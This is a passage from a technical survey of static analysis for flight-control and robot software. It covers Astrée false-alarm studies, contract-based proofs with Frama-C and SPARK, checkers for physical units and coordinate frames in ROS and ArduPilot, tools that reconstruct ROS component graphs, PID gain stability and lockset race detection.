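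If the integrator's `clamp` also uses these two comparisons, one NaN in `err` turns `I` into NaN, and `I` stays NaN because every later sum includes its previous value.

### Astrée on flight-control code

Researchers in Paris developed Astrée for flight-control software, and the company AbsInt now sells it. The main program in the study by Blanchet and colleagues had 132,000 lines of C, mostly generated from block diagrams. It had no recursion, allocated no memory while running and made little use of pointers, which made it easier to analyse. The difficulty was its roughly 10,000 global and static variables, many of which fed back into each other from one cycle to the next.

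An earlier version of the analyser raised 1,200 false alarms on this program. The team traced alarms to the places where ranges became too wide, then improved a domain or added a new one. A single improvement typically removed dozens of alarms. The refined analyser raised 11 false alarms, and 3 on some versions of the program. A run took 1 hour 40 minutes on an ordinary PC of the time, or 40 minutes when it used only the useful octagons. The invariant for the main loop filled 4.5 megabytes of text.

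To tune the tool, the team picked a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so that it could in principle treat every alarm as false. An analyser can later prove an alarm false by showing that the flagged operation is safe, which ten years of service cannot do.

Even a closely related program needed more tuning. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris (2007) describe a control program at Airbus with about 200,000 lines of C after preprocessing. Each run took about six hours, and the first gave 467 alarms. The engineers traced some of them to a synchronisation routine. Astrée overestimated the routine's output range, making it 200 times as wide as the input range. When the output of one copy of the routine fed another, the computed range soon reached the largest number the format can hold. No setting could fix this, so Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often, and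 327 alarms remained.

Delmas and Souyris insist on investigating every alarm, because one can hide another. Suppose `i` lies in [0, 10] and a program writes to entry `i` of a four-entry array, then divides by `x`, which is 1. Astrée raises an alarm for the write and continues with only the valid values of `i`, 0 to 3. A real write outside the array might set `x` to 0, and the division would then fail even though Astrée raised no alarm for it.

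### Cars, C++ and drones

Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues ran Astrée on three Bosch systems of 6,000 to 17,000 lines each. They wanted developers to be able to analyse a module before the rest of the system existed. The analyser must then account for every possible input and every possible result from missing functions, so it raises more false alarms. For instance, if a module divides by the result of a missing function `bar(x)`, the analyser reports a possible division by zero, even if the finished function will never return 0.

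Their framework uses contracts, which state what a function requires and what it guarantees, to reduce the problem. If Astrée has already analysed `bar` elsewhere and found that it always returns at least 1, the framework turns this result into a contract and the alarm disappears. The table gives the number of alarms.

| Analysis | Driver assistance (C) | Braking (C++) | Cruise control (C++) |
|---|---|---|---|
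| Whole system at once | 131 | 21 | 190 |
| Separate modules, limits from types only | 131 | 92 | 304 |
| With inferred contracts | 108 | 12 | 301 |
| With hand-written contracts as well | 102 | none written | 173 |

The count of 21 alarms for the whole braking system is misleadingly low because that analysis reached only 65% of the code, whereas the modular analysis reached 99%. Inferred contracts helped a great deal with braking but hardly at all with cruise control, where the modules depend on each other in complicated ways. For cruise control, 13 contracts written by experts removed 128 alarms.

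Code size also affects analysis time. On a control system with two million lines of C, a whole-system analysis ran for more than three days at low precision, and the team gave up on a high-precision run after several weeks. Analysing the system module by module took 12 hours. In a separate library of about a million lines, roughly 10% of the alarms called for a change to the code. The Bosch team considers that remarkably high, which suggests that the usual rate is much lower.

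C++ support is improving. AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker Release 25.04*, from 2025, adds general support for C++23, apart from a few features such as modules and coroutines. But an analyser that supports the language may still raise too many alarms on software like Autoware, which typically uses memory allocation and library containers much more freely than flight-control code does.

The broadest results for drones are older. *IKOS* (Brat, Navas and colleagues, 2014) used NASA's open-source analysis framework to look for out-of-bounds array accesses. The analysis settled 99% of the checks in the Paparazzi autopilot in 22 seconds, and 94% in Arduplane, ArduPilot's fixed-wing software, in six and a half minutes. It did not cover floating-point arithmetic, so it couldn't have handled the integrator. Three commercial analysers had rejected Paparazzi's source code because it used non-standard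 C. The team had also tried Polyspace on C and C++ code, where it left 20% to 50% of checks undecided, but that was in about 2003.

Two recent drone studies deal with smaller pieces of software and fall far short of a sound analysis of a complete C++ driving system. NASA flew drones with monitoring programs that warn, for example, before a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), a tool proved that the monitors' generated C code was correct, but the evidence that they would not crash came from randomised tests. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) applies bounded model checking to a drone's C code. This technique examines every execution up to a chosen number of loop repetitions, so it can miss errors that appear only after more repetitions.

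### Proof with contracts

A range analysis would accept an integrator that subtracts `0.01 * err` instead of adding it. `I` would still stay within [−1, 1] and nothing would overflow, but the drone would lean the wrong way. A contract that rules this out might be:

- requires: `I` is in [−1, 1] and `err` is in [−10, 10]
- ensures: the new `I` is in [−1, 1], and if `err` is at least 0, the new `I` is at least the old one

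Deductive verification works backwards from the "ensures" part to find what must be true beforehand. For the second guarantee there are three cases:

- If the sum is above 1, the new `I` is 1. The old `I` was at most 1, so the guarantee holds.
- If the sum is below −1, the old `I` must have been below −1 too, because `err` did not lower it. The contract excludes this.
- Otherwise the new `I` is the sum, which is at least the old `I`.

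With the sign error, the last case fails. For `I` = 0 and `err` = 10, the new value is −0.1.

Frama-C, an open-source platform for analysing C, has a plug-in called WP that checks code against contracts, which engineers write as special comments. WP turns the contracts into proof obligations, which are logical statements that must hold if the code is correct, and automatic solvers try to prove them. An option makes WP add obligations for run-time errors. Frama-C also includes Eva, an analyser that uses abstract interpretation. Frama-C's support for C++ is still experimental.

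In SPARK, contracts are part of the program text. The SPARK verifier, GNATprove, automatically generates proof obligations for run-time errors. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) distinguishes three levels of guarantee: the program initialises its data properly, it has no run-time errors, and it meets its functional specification. An unproved obligation resembles an alarm. As *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (2025) explains, either the statement is false or the prover needs more annotations. Loops often need annotations because a deductive tool generally relies on the programmer to supply the invariant that abstract interpretation would calculate.

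The extra guarantee takes effort. In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026) used Frama-C on two modules from Scania trucks. One warns the driver when the steering fluid is low, and the other blocks gearbox operations that could make the engine run too fast. WP proved all 80 obligations for the first and all 86 for the second, including those for run-time errors, in under 15 seconds per module. Writing the specifications and completing the proofs took about two person-weeks per module, even though the team could reuse some earlier contracts. The fluid module has 88 lines of C and 236 lines of contracts for WP. At two person-weeks per 88 lines, ArduPilot's 700,000 lines would take over 300 person-years, though practice and reuse would probably reduce this.

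By comparison, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues say a Bosch project gets its first results from their framework within a few days, while learning to use Astrée properly without it can take a month. That effort covers far more code but proves only the absence of run-time errors.

Teams can also use deductive tools to prove only the weaker guarantee, the absence of run-time errors. AdaCore, the company behind SPARK's tools, reports on its blog *Research Corner* that an intern took two months to rewrite the stabilisation code of the Crazyflie, a small quadcopter, in SPARK for this purpose. In *Verifying the Mathematical Library of a UAV Autopilot with Frama-C*, Pollien, Garion and colleagues proved the absence of run-time errors, along with some functional properties, for the part of Paparazzi that converts between representations of the drone's state. They kept the existing C code, whereas SPARK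 requires a rewrite in a language that few vehicle projects use.

Amilon and colleagues point out that code can satisfy its contract and still call a function in another module that it should not use, so they wrote a separate checker for such calls. Cppcheck also reported six MISRA violations in each of the proved modules.

### What the verdict assumes

A report of "no run-time errors" depends on several assumptions about things outside the analysed code:

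- Inputs stay within their declared ranges. For the program at Airbus, Delmas and Souyris declared a range for every hardware input and a maximum of 3.6 million cycles. At 100 cycles a second, that would be ten hours of operation. The cycle limit lets Astrée show that a counter won't overflow, but only for a machine that someone restarts in time.
- Library functions behave as their replacements do. Analysts often replace a function with a short description, or stub. The Airbus stub for the sine function returns some number between −1 and 1. The real function returns NaN if its input is infinite. The engineers also rewrote some assembly functions in C and removed others, so the analysis didn't cover the originals.
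- The compiler preserves the meaning of the source code. Some processors can multiply and add in one step with a single rounding, which may give a slightly different result from two separate steps. Blanchet and colleagues assume that the compiler doesn't use this instruction. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, reduces the risk of compiler errors.
- The hardware matches the analyser's settings. The size of an integer decides whether a sum overflows, and a faulty memory chip can change a value that the program never touched.
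- Other threads don't interfere. Two threads that use the same variable at the same time can cause a data race, which an analysis of one thread at a time doesn't cover.

The analyser itself may also contain bugs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2020 that Astrée met its criteria for sound analysis, according to AbsInt's *Fast and sound static analysis*. Proving the analyser correct is a stronger safeguard. Researchers did this for Verasco, which *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024) describes as built on CompCert's front end.

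## Checking physical units and coordinate frames

Code can pass every check for run-time errors and still add metres to centimetres. A C++ compiler accepts the sum because both values have the type `float`, which specifies how the computer stores a number but not its unit. General-purpose rule checkers have no rule against it either. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites research which found that mistakes with units and coordinate frames made up over 10% of the bugs in drone firmware, and that more than 30% of these mistakes caused crashes.

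### A near miss in centimetres

One such mistake is ArduPilot's bug 20286. A function predicts the vertical distance between a drone and an obstacle after a given number of seconds. In simplified notation:

```
speed = obstacle_speed - own_speed     # metres per second
gap = obstacle_height - own_height     # centimetres
return abs(gap - speed * time) / 100
```

Suppose the obstacle is 500 cm away and the gap is closing at 2 m/s. After 2 seconds the gap has shrunk by 4 m, or 400 cm, so the correct distance is |500 − 400| / 100 = 1 m. The code subtracts 4 instead of 400 and returns |500 − 4| / 100 = 4.96 m, so the drone does not detect that it will pass too close.

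A test in which neither object moves would not reveal the bug, because the faulty term is then zero.

### Units as types

Dimensional analysis is the check that physics students apply to their formulas. To automate it, a tool writes each unit as a list of exponents. Metres per second, for example, has exponent 1 for metres and −1 for seconds. The rules then work like the type rules of a programming language:

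| Code | Requirement | Unit of the result |
|---|---|---|
| `a * b` | none | add the exponents |
| `a / b` | none | subtract the exponents |
| `sqrt(a)` | none | halve the exponents |
| `a + b`, `a - b` | same unit | that unit |
| `a < b`, `a == b` | same unit | none (true or false) |
| `x = a` | same unit | that unit |

Multiplying a speed by a time adds the exponents of their units, giving 1 for metres and −1 + 1 = 0 for seconds, so the result is a length. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) describes a compiler that applies such rules. If `F` is a force, `m` a mass, `a` an acceleration and `v` a velocity, the compiler accepts `F - m*a` because both terms are in kg·m/s². It rejects `F - m*v` because the second term is in kg·m/s.

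To detect bug 20286, a tool has to record the scale of each value as well as its dimension exponents. The bug is a subtraction that mixes centimetres and metres. Both are units of length, so a tool that records only dimensions would not flag it.

Programmers can declare units in F#, or in C++ with the library boost::units, but few robot developers do. Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017), in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, found that only 3 of 213 open-source robot systems used boost::units, and Taylor and colleagues found no unit libraries in popular open-source drone firmware. Declaring the unit of every variable in an existing autopilot would take a lot of work, so researchers have looked for ways to infer units from information already available.

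### Phriky-Units: reading units from ROS messages

ROS programs exchange standard messages, and their documentation specifies most of the units. For instance, the field `linear.x` of an odometry message holds metres per second. Ore and colleagues spent three to four days listing the units of 246 such fields and return values. Their tool, Phriky-Units, uses this list to assign units to variables in any C++ program that uses the messages, then applies the rules of dimensional analysis to each statement.

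Many variables still have no known unit. If the program multiplies a speed by an unknown `k`, Phriky-Units treats the unit of the result as unknown, since `k` could be a time, a mass or a plain number. If the program adds `k` to a speed, the tool assumes `k` is also a speed, because otherwise the sum would be a mistake. When it reports a mismatch that involves an unknown unit, it marks the report as low-confidence.

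An angle in radians is an arc length divided by a radius, so the length units cancel and the angle acts as a plain number in multiplication. For example, a wheel with a radius of 0.1 m that turns at 2 radians per second moves at 0.2 m/s. But adding an angle to an unrelated plain number is usually a mistake. Phriky-Units therefore ignores radians in multiplication and treats them as a separate unit in addition.

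The tool analysed 934,124 lines from the 213 systems in 108 minutes and found inconsistencies in 11% of the systems. The researchers checked each report by hand. Of the 46 high-confidence reports, 40 (87%) were true. Of the 171 low-confidence reports, 64 were true and 107 were false, often because the code used a bare constant whose unit the tool couldn't determine.

"True" here means that the units really clashed, whether or not the robot misbehaved. In 33 of the 40 high-confidence cases, a variable held different units at different times or held a unit that its documentation didn't allow. Only seven were additions or comparisons of different units. For example, the code of a robot called Romeo added metres to square metres when calculating the distance to its goal. Its developers fixed this as soon as the researchers asked about it.

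Ten robotics researchers also judged eight examples of code reported for inconsistent units. They called the inconsistency problematic in 45 of 80 answers, possibly problematic in 27 and unproblematic in 8. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that experts often need to know more about a program before they can call such an inconsistency a bug.

### Phys: guessing units from names

A variable called `wheel_diam` probably holds a length, even if it has no connection to a ROS message. *Phys* (Kate, Ore and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that weighs such hints by their reliability. A name is weak evidence, with a weight of 0.7. Operations are stronger evidence, with a weight of 0.95. For example, a value passed to `sin` is almost certainly in radians, and two values added together probably have the same unit. Phys passes these probabilities between connected variables until they settle, then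 gives each variable its most likely unit.

This method found a mistake in the control software of the Summit XL, a wheeled robot. To correct a wheel's speed, the program subtracted a target in metres per second from a measured rotation rate in radians per second. The target's variable was called `q1`, which doesn't indicate its units, but Phys traced its value back through several calculations to `linearSpeedXMps_` and a ROS speed command. It assigned a probability of 0.81 to `q1` being in metres per second.

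If the wheel has a radius of 0.1 m and the target speed is 1 m/s, the wheel should turn at 10 radians per second, but the controller drives it toward 1, so the robot moves at a tenth of the intended speed. Kate and colleagues point out that engineers tend to blame the low-level controller in such cases and make it more sensitive, which can make the robot unstable.

In 30 randomly chosen files, Phys found 54 true inconsistencies and Phriky-Units found 43. Eight of the additional inconsistencies Phys found were in the Summit XL file. The study's headline result is more impressive. Phys made 103% more reports than Phriky-Units, and 85% of its reports were true. But that result also covers 60 files that the researchers drew only from those where Phys had already reported something, which favours Phys.

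Variable names can also be misleading, and some of the false alarms involved a variable called `width` that was really a scaling factor. Phys can't detect bug 20286 because it treats centimetres and metres as the same unit.

### PhysFrame: the same units, different axes

Two positions in metres are still incompatible if they are relative to different coordinate frames. A coordinate frame consists of an origin and the directions of three axes. By ROS convention, the axes of a robot's body point forward, left and up, while those of a camera image point right, down and forward. An obstacle five metres straight ahead is therefore at (0, 0, 5) for the camera. If the camera is at the centre of the robot, the same obstacle is at (5, 0, 0) for the body. A program that uses the camera's coordinates as body coordinates without converting them places the obstacle five metres above the robot.

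ROS arranges frames in a tree. Developers supply the conversion between each frame and its parent, and ROS combines these to convert between any two frames. *PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simple robot with 12 such conversions, from which ROS can produce 156. An error in one supplied conversion affects every conversion that ROS builds from it.

The tool PhysFrame treats coordinate frames as types. It reads frame names from the code and from launch files, which specify how to start a robot's programs. It then checks that the frames form a tree and that each message names its frame. For rotations, it replaces a matrix of constants with a description of where the axes point afterwards.

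The study illustrates this with code that connects ROS to ORB-SLAM2, a program that builds a map from camera images and uses camera-style axes. The code should have converted from ROS's axes to ORB-SLAM2's, applied the camera's rotation, and converted back, but it left out the last step. PhysFrame combined the three constant matrices in the code and found that they turned "forward, left, up" into "right, down, forward". Both sides should use ROS's "forward, left, up" axes, so the tool reported an error. The corrected code passes the check.

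In 180 ROS projects, PhysFrame reported 190 inconsistencies, of which 154 were real. Most of these were less serious than the ORB-SLAM2 bug. In 100 of them, a developer had not filled in a frame's name, and in another 29, a variable's name had the two frames the wrong way round. The study classes only 16 as correctness problems and the other 138 as technical debt, meaning flaws that may cause trouble when someone changes or reuses the code.

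PhysFrame did worse on incorrect conversions, where 8 of 17 reports were true. One difficulty is that a 90-degree rotation may be a change of convention or may just describe a part mounted sideways, and the tool has to assume it is a change of convention. The researchers reported 52 of the true cases to developers and received 18 replies. In 15 of these, the developers fixed or acknowledged the problem.

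### SA4U: scale, frames and simulated flights

Drone software can also mix up altitude frames. A height of 20 metres may be measured from sea level, the take-off point or the ground below. In the ArduPilot forum thread *Quad rises to 40m before landing*, a developer traced a drone's unexpected climb to code that ignored the altitude frame specified in a landing command. The drone would have climbed much higher without the altitude limit its owner had set.

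PhysFrame relies on ROS, so it can't check ArduPilot. Taylor and colleagues developed SA4U for ArduPilot and PX4, which communicate with ground stations using the MAVLink message format. MAVLink's definition files specify units for thousands of fields, and similar quantities can be in different units. More than 450 fields are in metres and 35 are in centimetres. Over 100 hold times in microseconds, and 60 use milliseconds.

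SA4U gives each value a scale, a list of exponents and a frame. It stores the scale as a power of ten relative to the standard unit, so a metre has scale 0 and a centimetre has scale −2. In bug 20286, `gap` has scale −2 and `speed * time` has scale 0, so subtracting one from the other is an error. Multiplying two values multiplies their conversion factors, which adds their scales, so a square centimetre has scale −4. Because the tool only adds and subtracts scales, it can always decide whether they are consistent. This would not be guaranteed if it had to multiply unknown factors.

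Many variables in the firmware never come directly from a message. To find their units, SA4U records their values during a simulated flight and compares them with quantities that the simulator knows, such as the drone's altitude in metres. It looks for three patterns:

- The variable always stays close to the known quantity, so it probably has the same unit.
- It is always a fixed multiple of the known quantity. A variable that is always 100 times the altitude in metres probably holds the altitude in centimetres.
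- The known quantity eventually reaches the variable's value. The variable `target_altitude` fits this pattern, because the drone climbs until it gets there.

This step runs the program, so SA4U is only partly a static tool, and the units inferred this way are informed guesses. In tests of SA4U, these units came from one flight plan with a take-off, eight waypoints and a landing.

The static step turns each statement into constraints on the units of its variables. For example, the assignment `x = gap` requires `x` and `gap` to have the same scale. The solver Z3 then searches for units that satisfy all the constraints together, across function boundaries. If none exist, SA4U reports an error.

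In MAVLink, one field of a message often specifies the frame of another. In bug 16903, ArduPilot received the angle to an obstacle and stored it without checking its frame. If a sensor on the drone's right side detected an obstacle straight in front of itself and sent an angle of 0 in its own frame, ArduPilot would record the obstacle as ahead of the drone. The fix discards any message whose frame is not the drone's body. SA4U takes such checks into account, so it raises no alarm on the corrected code.

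SA4U found 14 previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, 12 of them in code that handles MAVLink messages. Phys found none of these, even after the researchers gave it the MAVLink units. Most of the bugs involve coordinate frames, and one is in a satellite-positioning driver that failed to convert milliseconds to microseconds. Most also span several functions. The researchers suspect that developers catch simpler mistakes themselves, because even a basic manual test is likely to expose an error within one function.

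The tool found five of six known bugs from an earlier study. It missed the sixth because it wrongly treated a multiplication as a conversion between frames. It analysed ArduPilot's 848,562 lines in about 37 minutes.

The drawback is a high rate of false alarms. SA4U reported 32 errors in five randomly chosen files, of which 20, counting duplicates, were real. Some false alarms occurred because the simulation step inferred the wrong unit, such as centimetres for an altitude in metres. Others came from conversion functions that the tool didn't recognise. None of the four tools is sound.

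### Mismatches on purpose

Developers sometimes break the rules of dimensional analysis knowingly. For *Is it a Bug?* (2024), Canelas, Tabor and colleagues ran Phys on 970 files of ROS code and examined the 180 mismatches that it reported in 115 of them. They sorted the genuine mismatches into three types:

- **Unintentional** mismatches are ordinary bugs. In one program, a developer typed `dth`, a change in angle, instead of `vth`, the rate of turning. At 50 updates a second, the program would report a fiftieth of the true rate. This type also includes storing data in the wrong kind of message, such as a difference between two positions in a message for velocities.
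- **Unforced** mismatches are deliberate but avoidable. One developer used a single constant, `max_velocity = 0.1`, to limit both the forward speed and the rate of turning. Anyone who later raises the speed limit will also let the robot turn faster. Others put an angle in an unused position field to avoid sending a second message.
- **Paradigmatic** mismatches come from standard methods in robotics, such as treating the sine of a small angle as equal to the angle. That approximation occurred once. More typical examples are formulas for steering and feedback control.

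Ordinary programming errors such as typos and careless copying made up only a minority of the mismatches.

The main example of a paradigmatic mismatch is differential drive, in which a robot steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds. The code for the left wheel is often `left = linear - angular`, which subtracts radians per second from metres per second. Canelas and colleagues consider this mismatch inevitable and want tools to ignore it.

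Calling the unit mismatch "inevitable" goes too far, because the units match in the full formula, which multiplies the rate of turning by half the distance between the wheels. If the wheels are 0.4 m apart and the robot should drive at 0.5 m/s while turning at 1 radian per second, the left wheel should move at 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.3 m/s. The short formula leaves out the half-distance and gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which would drive the wheel backwards. It can still work if another part of the program corrects the scale or if someone has tuned the commands by hand. The alarm therefore points to a missing length, which the developer may have left out on purpose or forgotten. A tool that ignored every such pattern would miss the cases where the developer forgot it.

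Similarly, a simple feedback controller computes `turn_rate = gain * angle_error`. If a tool treats `gain` as a plain number, the code appears to assign an angle to a rate. But the gain has a unit, "per second", that nobody wrote down. With a gain of 2 per second, an error of 0.1 radians gives a rate of 0.2 radians per second, so the units agree.

Still, the objection matters in practice, because developers who get repeated alarms about working code tend to stop reading them. Canelas and colleagues suggest that tools sort their reports, so that developers fix unintentional mismatches at once, see unforced ones as warnings and don't see paradigmatic ones at all. This is difficult for a tool that examines one file at a time, as Phys does, because whether an angle in a position field is a bug or harmless depends on which of the two the receiving program expects.

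### Units at the interface

The best-known unit error also happened between two programs. According to *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026), NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because ground software produced values in pound-force-seconds and the navigation system required newton-seconds. Each program could have been internally consistent, so a checker needs the units from both programs to catch the error.

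Documentation is not always a reliable source for units and frames. On PX4's page for its *FollowTargetEstimator* message, the column for units and frames is empty, and the units are in the descriptions instead. The page gives the target's acceleration in m^2/s instead of m/s². A tool that took its units from this page would raise false alarms on correct code.

Programs can also convert units incorrectly, even when programmers declare those units. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (2026) mentions a weather model that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶. Existing systems with declared units treat a conversion factor as an ordinary number, so they don't prevent a program from using the wrong one. The paper proposes a built-in conversion operation that takes the two units and supplies the factor. The compiler accepts the conversion only if both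 units have the same dimension, so a program can convert grams to micrograms but not to metres.

*ECM Contracts* (2026) describes a checker that compares the declared interfaces of ROS 2 modules, including their units and frames, before the modules run together. It can catch a mismatch between two modules without analysing the code inside either. But it compares names and has no model of the geometry behind them. If a developer invents a frame name, the checker can only test whether the other module uses exactly the same text, and can miss a real conflict.

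## Checking connections, settings and timing between components

A robot can fail because of how its components fit together, even when each component works correctly on its own. Autoware.AI, the ROS 1 predecessor of today's Autoware, had a component that published map data on topics such as `line_class` and `point_class`. Its developers shortened the names to `line` and `point`, but three components that used the data still subscribed to the old names and received nothing. *ROSDiscover* (Timperley, Dürschmid and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers took two months to find and fix the bug.

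### Rebuilding the graph of components

The tool ROSDiscover reconstructs the graph of components and topics without starting the robot. It first searches each component's C++ code for the calls that create publishers and subscribers. In about three quarters of these calls, the topic name appears as plain text. In the rest, the name comes from a variable, which the tool traces back. If the value depends on a setting or a function argument, the tool keeps it as a symbol to fill in later.

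The missing values are often in the launch files, which can also rename topics. For example, a launch file can start two copies of a component that subscribes to the topic `camera`, and connect one copy to `left_camera` and the other to `right_camera`. ROSDiscover reads these files, fills in the missing values and connects every publisher and subscriber whose final topic names match.

ROSDiscover then checks the graph against a few rules. Reporting every subscriber without a publisher would cause too many false alarms, because reusable components often have inputs that a particular robot doesn't need. It therefore looks for a likely partner, such as an unused publisher with a similar message type. It also reports connections where the two sides expect different message types.

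Across five robot systems, the tool worked out all the relevant arguments in 87% of 1,306 calls, not counting 29 components on which the analysis crashed. To test complete graphs, the researchers ran three of the robots in simulation and recorded the real connections. The recovered graphs lacked 9% of the observed elements, a small sample of 44, and 7% of the elements in the graphs were wrong or never appeared. The researchers also had to describe 15 components by hand, ten of them connected with the simulator.

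ROSDiscover did less well at finding bugs. It detected 8 of 19 documented ones, and for some of these the researchers had to add a subscriber that the original system lacked. It could in principle have detected another eight, but it had not recovered enough of the graph. It also raised 15 alarms on the three complete robots. The researchers counted these alarms as false because they assumed those systems were correct.

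Some bugs depend on what a component does with its input. This is a simplified version of a trajectory component from Autoware.AI:

```
pose_known = false

when an odom_pose message arrives:
    pose_known = true

10 times a second:
    if pose_known: publish(next_waypoint)
```

No other component published `odom_pose`, so this one waited forever. The graph shows that the input is unused, but not that the component is useless without it. *ROSInfer* (Dürschmid, Timperley and colleagues, 2024) extended ROSDiscover to infer a state machine for each component. This component's state machine has two states, `pose_known` false and `pose_known` true. The component publishes only when `pose_known` is true, and only an `odom_pose` message can make it true. Since no other component sends that message, the tool can conclude that this one will never publish.

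The researchers compared the inferred models with 149 that they had written by hand:

| Part of the model | Share found | Share of findings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic actions | 93% | 100% |
| Reactions to messages and other events | 82% | 91% |
| State variables | 71% | 76% |
| Changes of state | 69% | 88% |

ROSInfer often misses conditions that depend on a data structure, such as whether a map is still empty. It also misses triggers that arrive over a serial cable or a car's internal network instead of through ROS. But it can find three of the bugs that ROSDiscover missed, which brings the total to 11 of 19. Analysing all of Autoware.AI took 3.8 hours, whereas writing the models by hand for far fewer components took about 120 hours.

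These results are for ROS 1, which reached end of life on 31 May 2025, according to *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026). For ROS 2, *Inference of access policies through static analysis* (Zanatta, Caiazza and colleagues, 2025) uses abstract interpretation to extract the graph, then derives security rules that give each component only the access it needs. Another approach is to start each component and query ROS for the topics it uses. *Modeling Components and Connections in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a tool that does this in isolated containers, but many components crashed because the tool could not infer their start-up arguments.

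ROS 2 introduced quality-of-service settings for publishers and subscribers, and incompatible settings can also prevent a connection. For example, a subscriber that requires reliable delivery will not connect to a publisher that offers only "best effort", even if the topic name and message type match. *Dependency Chain Analysis of ROS 2 DDS QoS Policies* (2025) presents QoS Guard, which checks configuration files against 41 rules about how these settings depend on each other.

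### What the tools leave out

In *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS*, Canelas, Fonseca and Schmerl (2024) analysed 228 questions from a ROS help forum to find out which configuration mistakes developers make. They sorted the problems into 50 types and searched the research literature from 2018 to 2022 for ways of detecting or preventing them. The 18 techniques they found addressed 23 of the types. This figure overstates the coverage of static analysis, because eight of the techniques work only by running the system, and a type counted as covered even if a technique handled it for only one kind of robot.

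None of the techniques covered problems with launch files, missing or unsuitable components, or timing. In one timing problem, a robot with two cameras had a display component that needed a left image, a right image and a depth image computed from them. The depth image took so long to compute that, by the time it arrived, newer camera images had pushed the matching pair out of the queue. This can happen even when the names, types and units are all correct. The developer could fix the problem with a longer queue or a slower camera rate, but a tool would need information about how long the computation takes to detect it.

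### Settings that are safe one at a time

Flight controllers have many adjustable parameters. The most important include the three gains of a PID controller, which corrects the error between a desired value and a measured one. The proportional gain, k_p, multiplies the current error. The integral gain, k_i, multiplies the error accumulated over time, as in the integrator that makes a drone lean into the wind. The derivative gain, k_d, multiplies the rate at which the error changes.

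Control theory can show which gains are stable for a simple model of the drone. Let x be the drone's distance from its target and u the controller's output, and suppose the drone obeys x″ + a₂x′ + a₁x = u, where a₁ and a₂ are constants. The error is −x. Inserting the PID formula for u and differentiating once gives:

```
x''' + (k_d + a2) x'' + (k_p + a1) x' + k_i x = 0
```

By the Routh-Hurwitz criterion, x settles to zero if and only if all three coefficients are positive and (k_p + a₁)(k_d + a₂) > k_i.

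Suppose a₁ is 0, a₂ is 1, k_i is 0.8 and k_d is 0.4. With k_p = 1, the product is 1.4, which is greater than 0.8, so the drone is stable. With k_p = 0.1, the product falls to 0.14 and the drone is unstable. ArduPilot's documented ranges allow both settings, since k_p may be anything from 0.1 to 6. Separate ranges for each gain can't exclude the bad combination without also excluding good ones, because the limit for each gain depends on the other two.

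In *RouthSearch*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried the gains 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4 on a simulated ArduPilot drone and ordered it to return home. The drone circled its home without landing, because the code starts the landing only when the drone is close enough to its destination. ArduPilot's developers acknowledged the problem.

The only static analysis in RouthSearch is its use of inequalities to estimate where the boundary between good and bad gains lies. The real boundary also depends on the flight mode, sensor noise and the details of the code, and a₁ and a₂ are unknown, so RouthSearch finds it by simulation. It fixes k_p and follows the edge of the stable region through combinations of k_i and k_d, flying a simulated mission at each step. A checker compares each flight log with rules for the mode, such as "a drone returning home below the set altitude must climb". Following the edge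 avoids simulating every combination in ArduPilot's documented ranges. There are about six million at the step sizes the team chose, and one simulated flight can take several minutes.

Across eight flight modes of PX4 and ArduPilot, 92.0% of the gain combinations that RouthSearch classed as bad really were bad, and it missed 15.3% of the bad ones. The miss rate reached 31.2% in ArduPilot's Zigzag mode. Wang and colleagues attribute this to gains that are stable but so weak that the drone takes too long to settle, since the criterion does not cover settling time. The reference answers came from the same simulators and checker, so the percentages do not show how well the boundary fits a real drone.

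Han, Yu and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *RisConFix* that recommended values can make flight unstable when combined. Their system waits until a drone flies abnormally, then uses a language model to generate new settings. With the better of two models, it repaired 97% of 1,421 risky ArduPilot configurations. This is a useful fallback, but a check before take-off is safer because a drone may crash before the repair takes effect.

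### Two callbacks and one position

A callback is a function that ROS runs when a message arrives or a timer expires. Suppose one callback stores the robot's position and another uses it to decide whether to brake:

```
on_pose(msg):
    pos.x = msg.x
    pos.y = msg.y

on_timer():
    if distance(pos, obstacle) < 5: brake()
```

If a correction moves the estimated position from (0, 0) to (3, 4), the timer callback might read it between the two assignments. It would calculate the distance from (3, 0), where the robot has never been. This is a data race, in which two threads access the same memory at the same time, at least one of them writes, and nothing coordinates them.

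The usual remedy is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. Lockset analysis checks whether programmers have used locks consistently. It follows each thread's code and records the set of locks that the thread certainly holds at each access to shared data. Taking a lock adds it to the set, and releasing it removes it. Where two branches meet, the analysis keeps only the locks held on both. It reports a race if two threads that can run at the same time access the same variable, at least one of them writes to it, and their lock sets at those accesses have no lock in common.

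If `on_pose` holds a lock `m` during its assignments and `on_timer` holds none, the sets are {m} and {}, so the analysis raises an alarm. It also raises one for {m} and {n}, since two different locks don't exclude each other. But if `on_pose` releases `m` after writing `pos.x` and takes it again to write `pos.y`, while `on_timer` holds `m` as it reads, every access has `m` in its set. The analysis then raises no alarm, even though `on_timer` can still read (3, 0).

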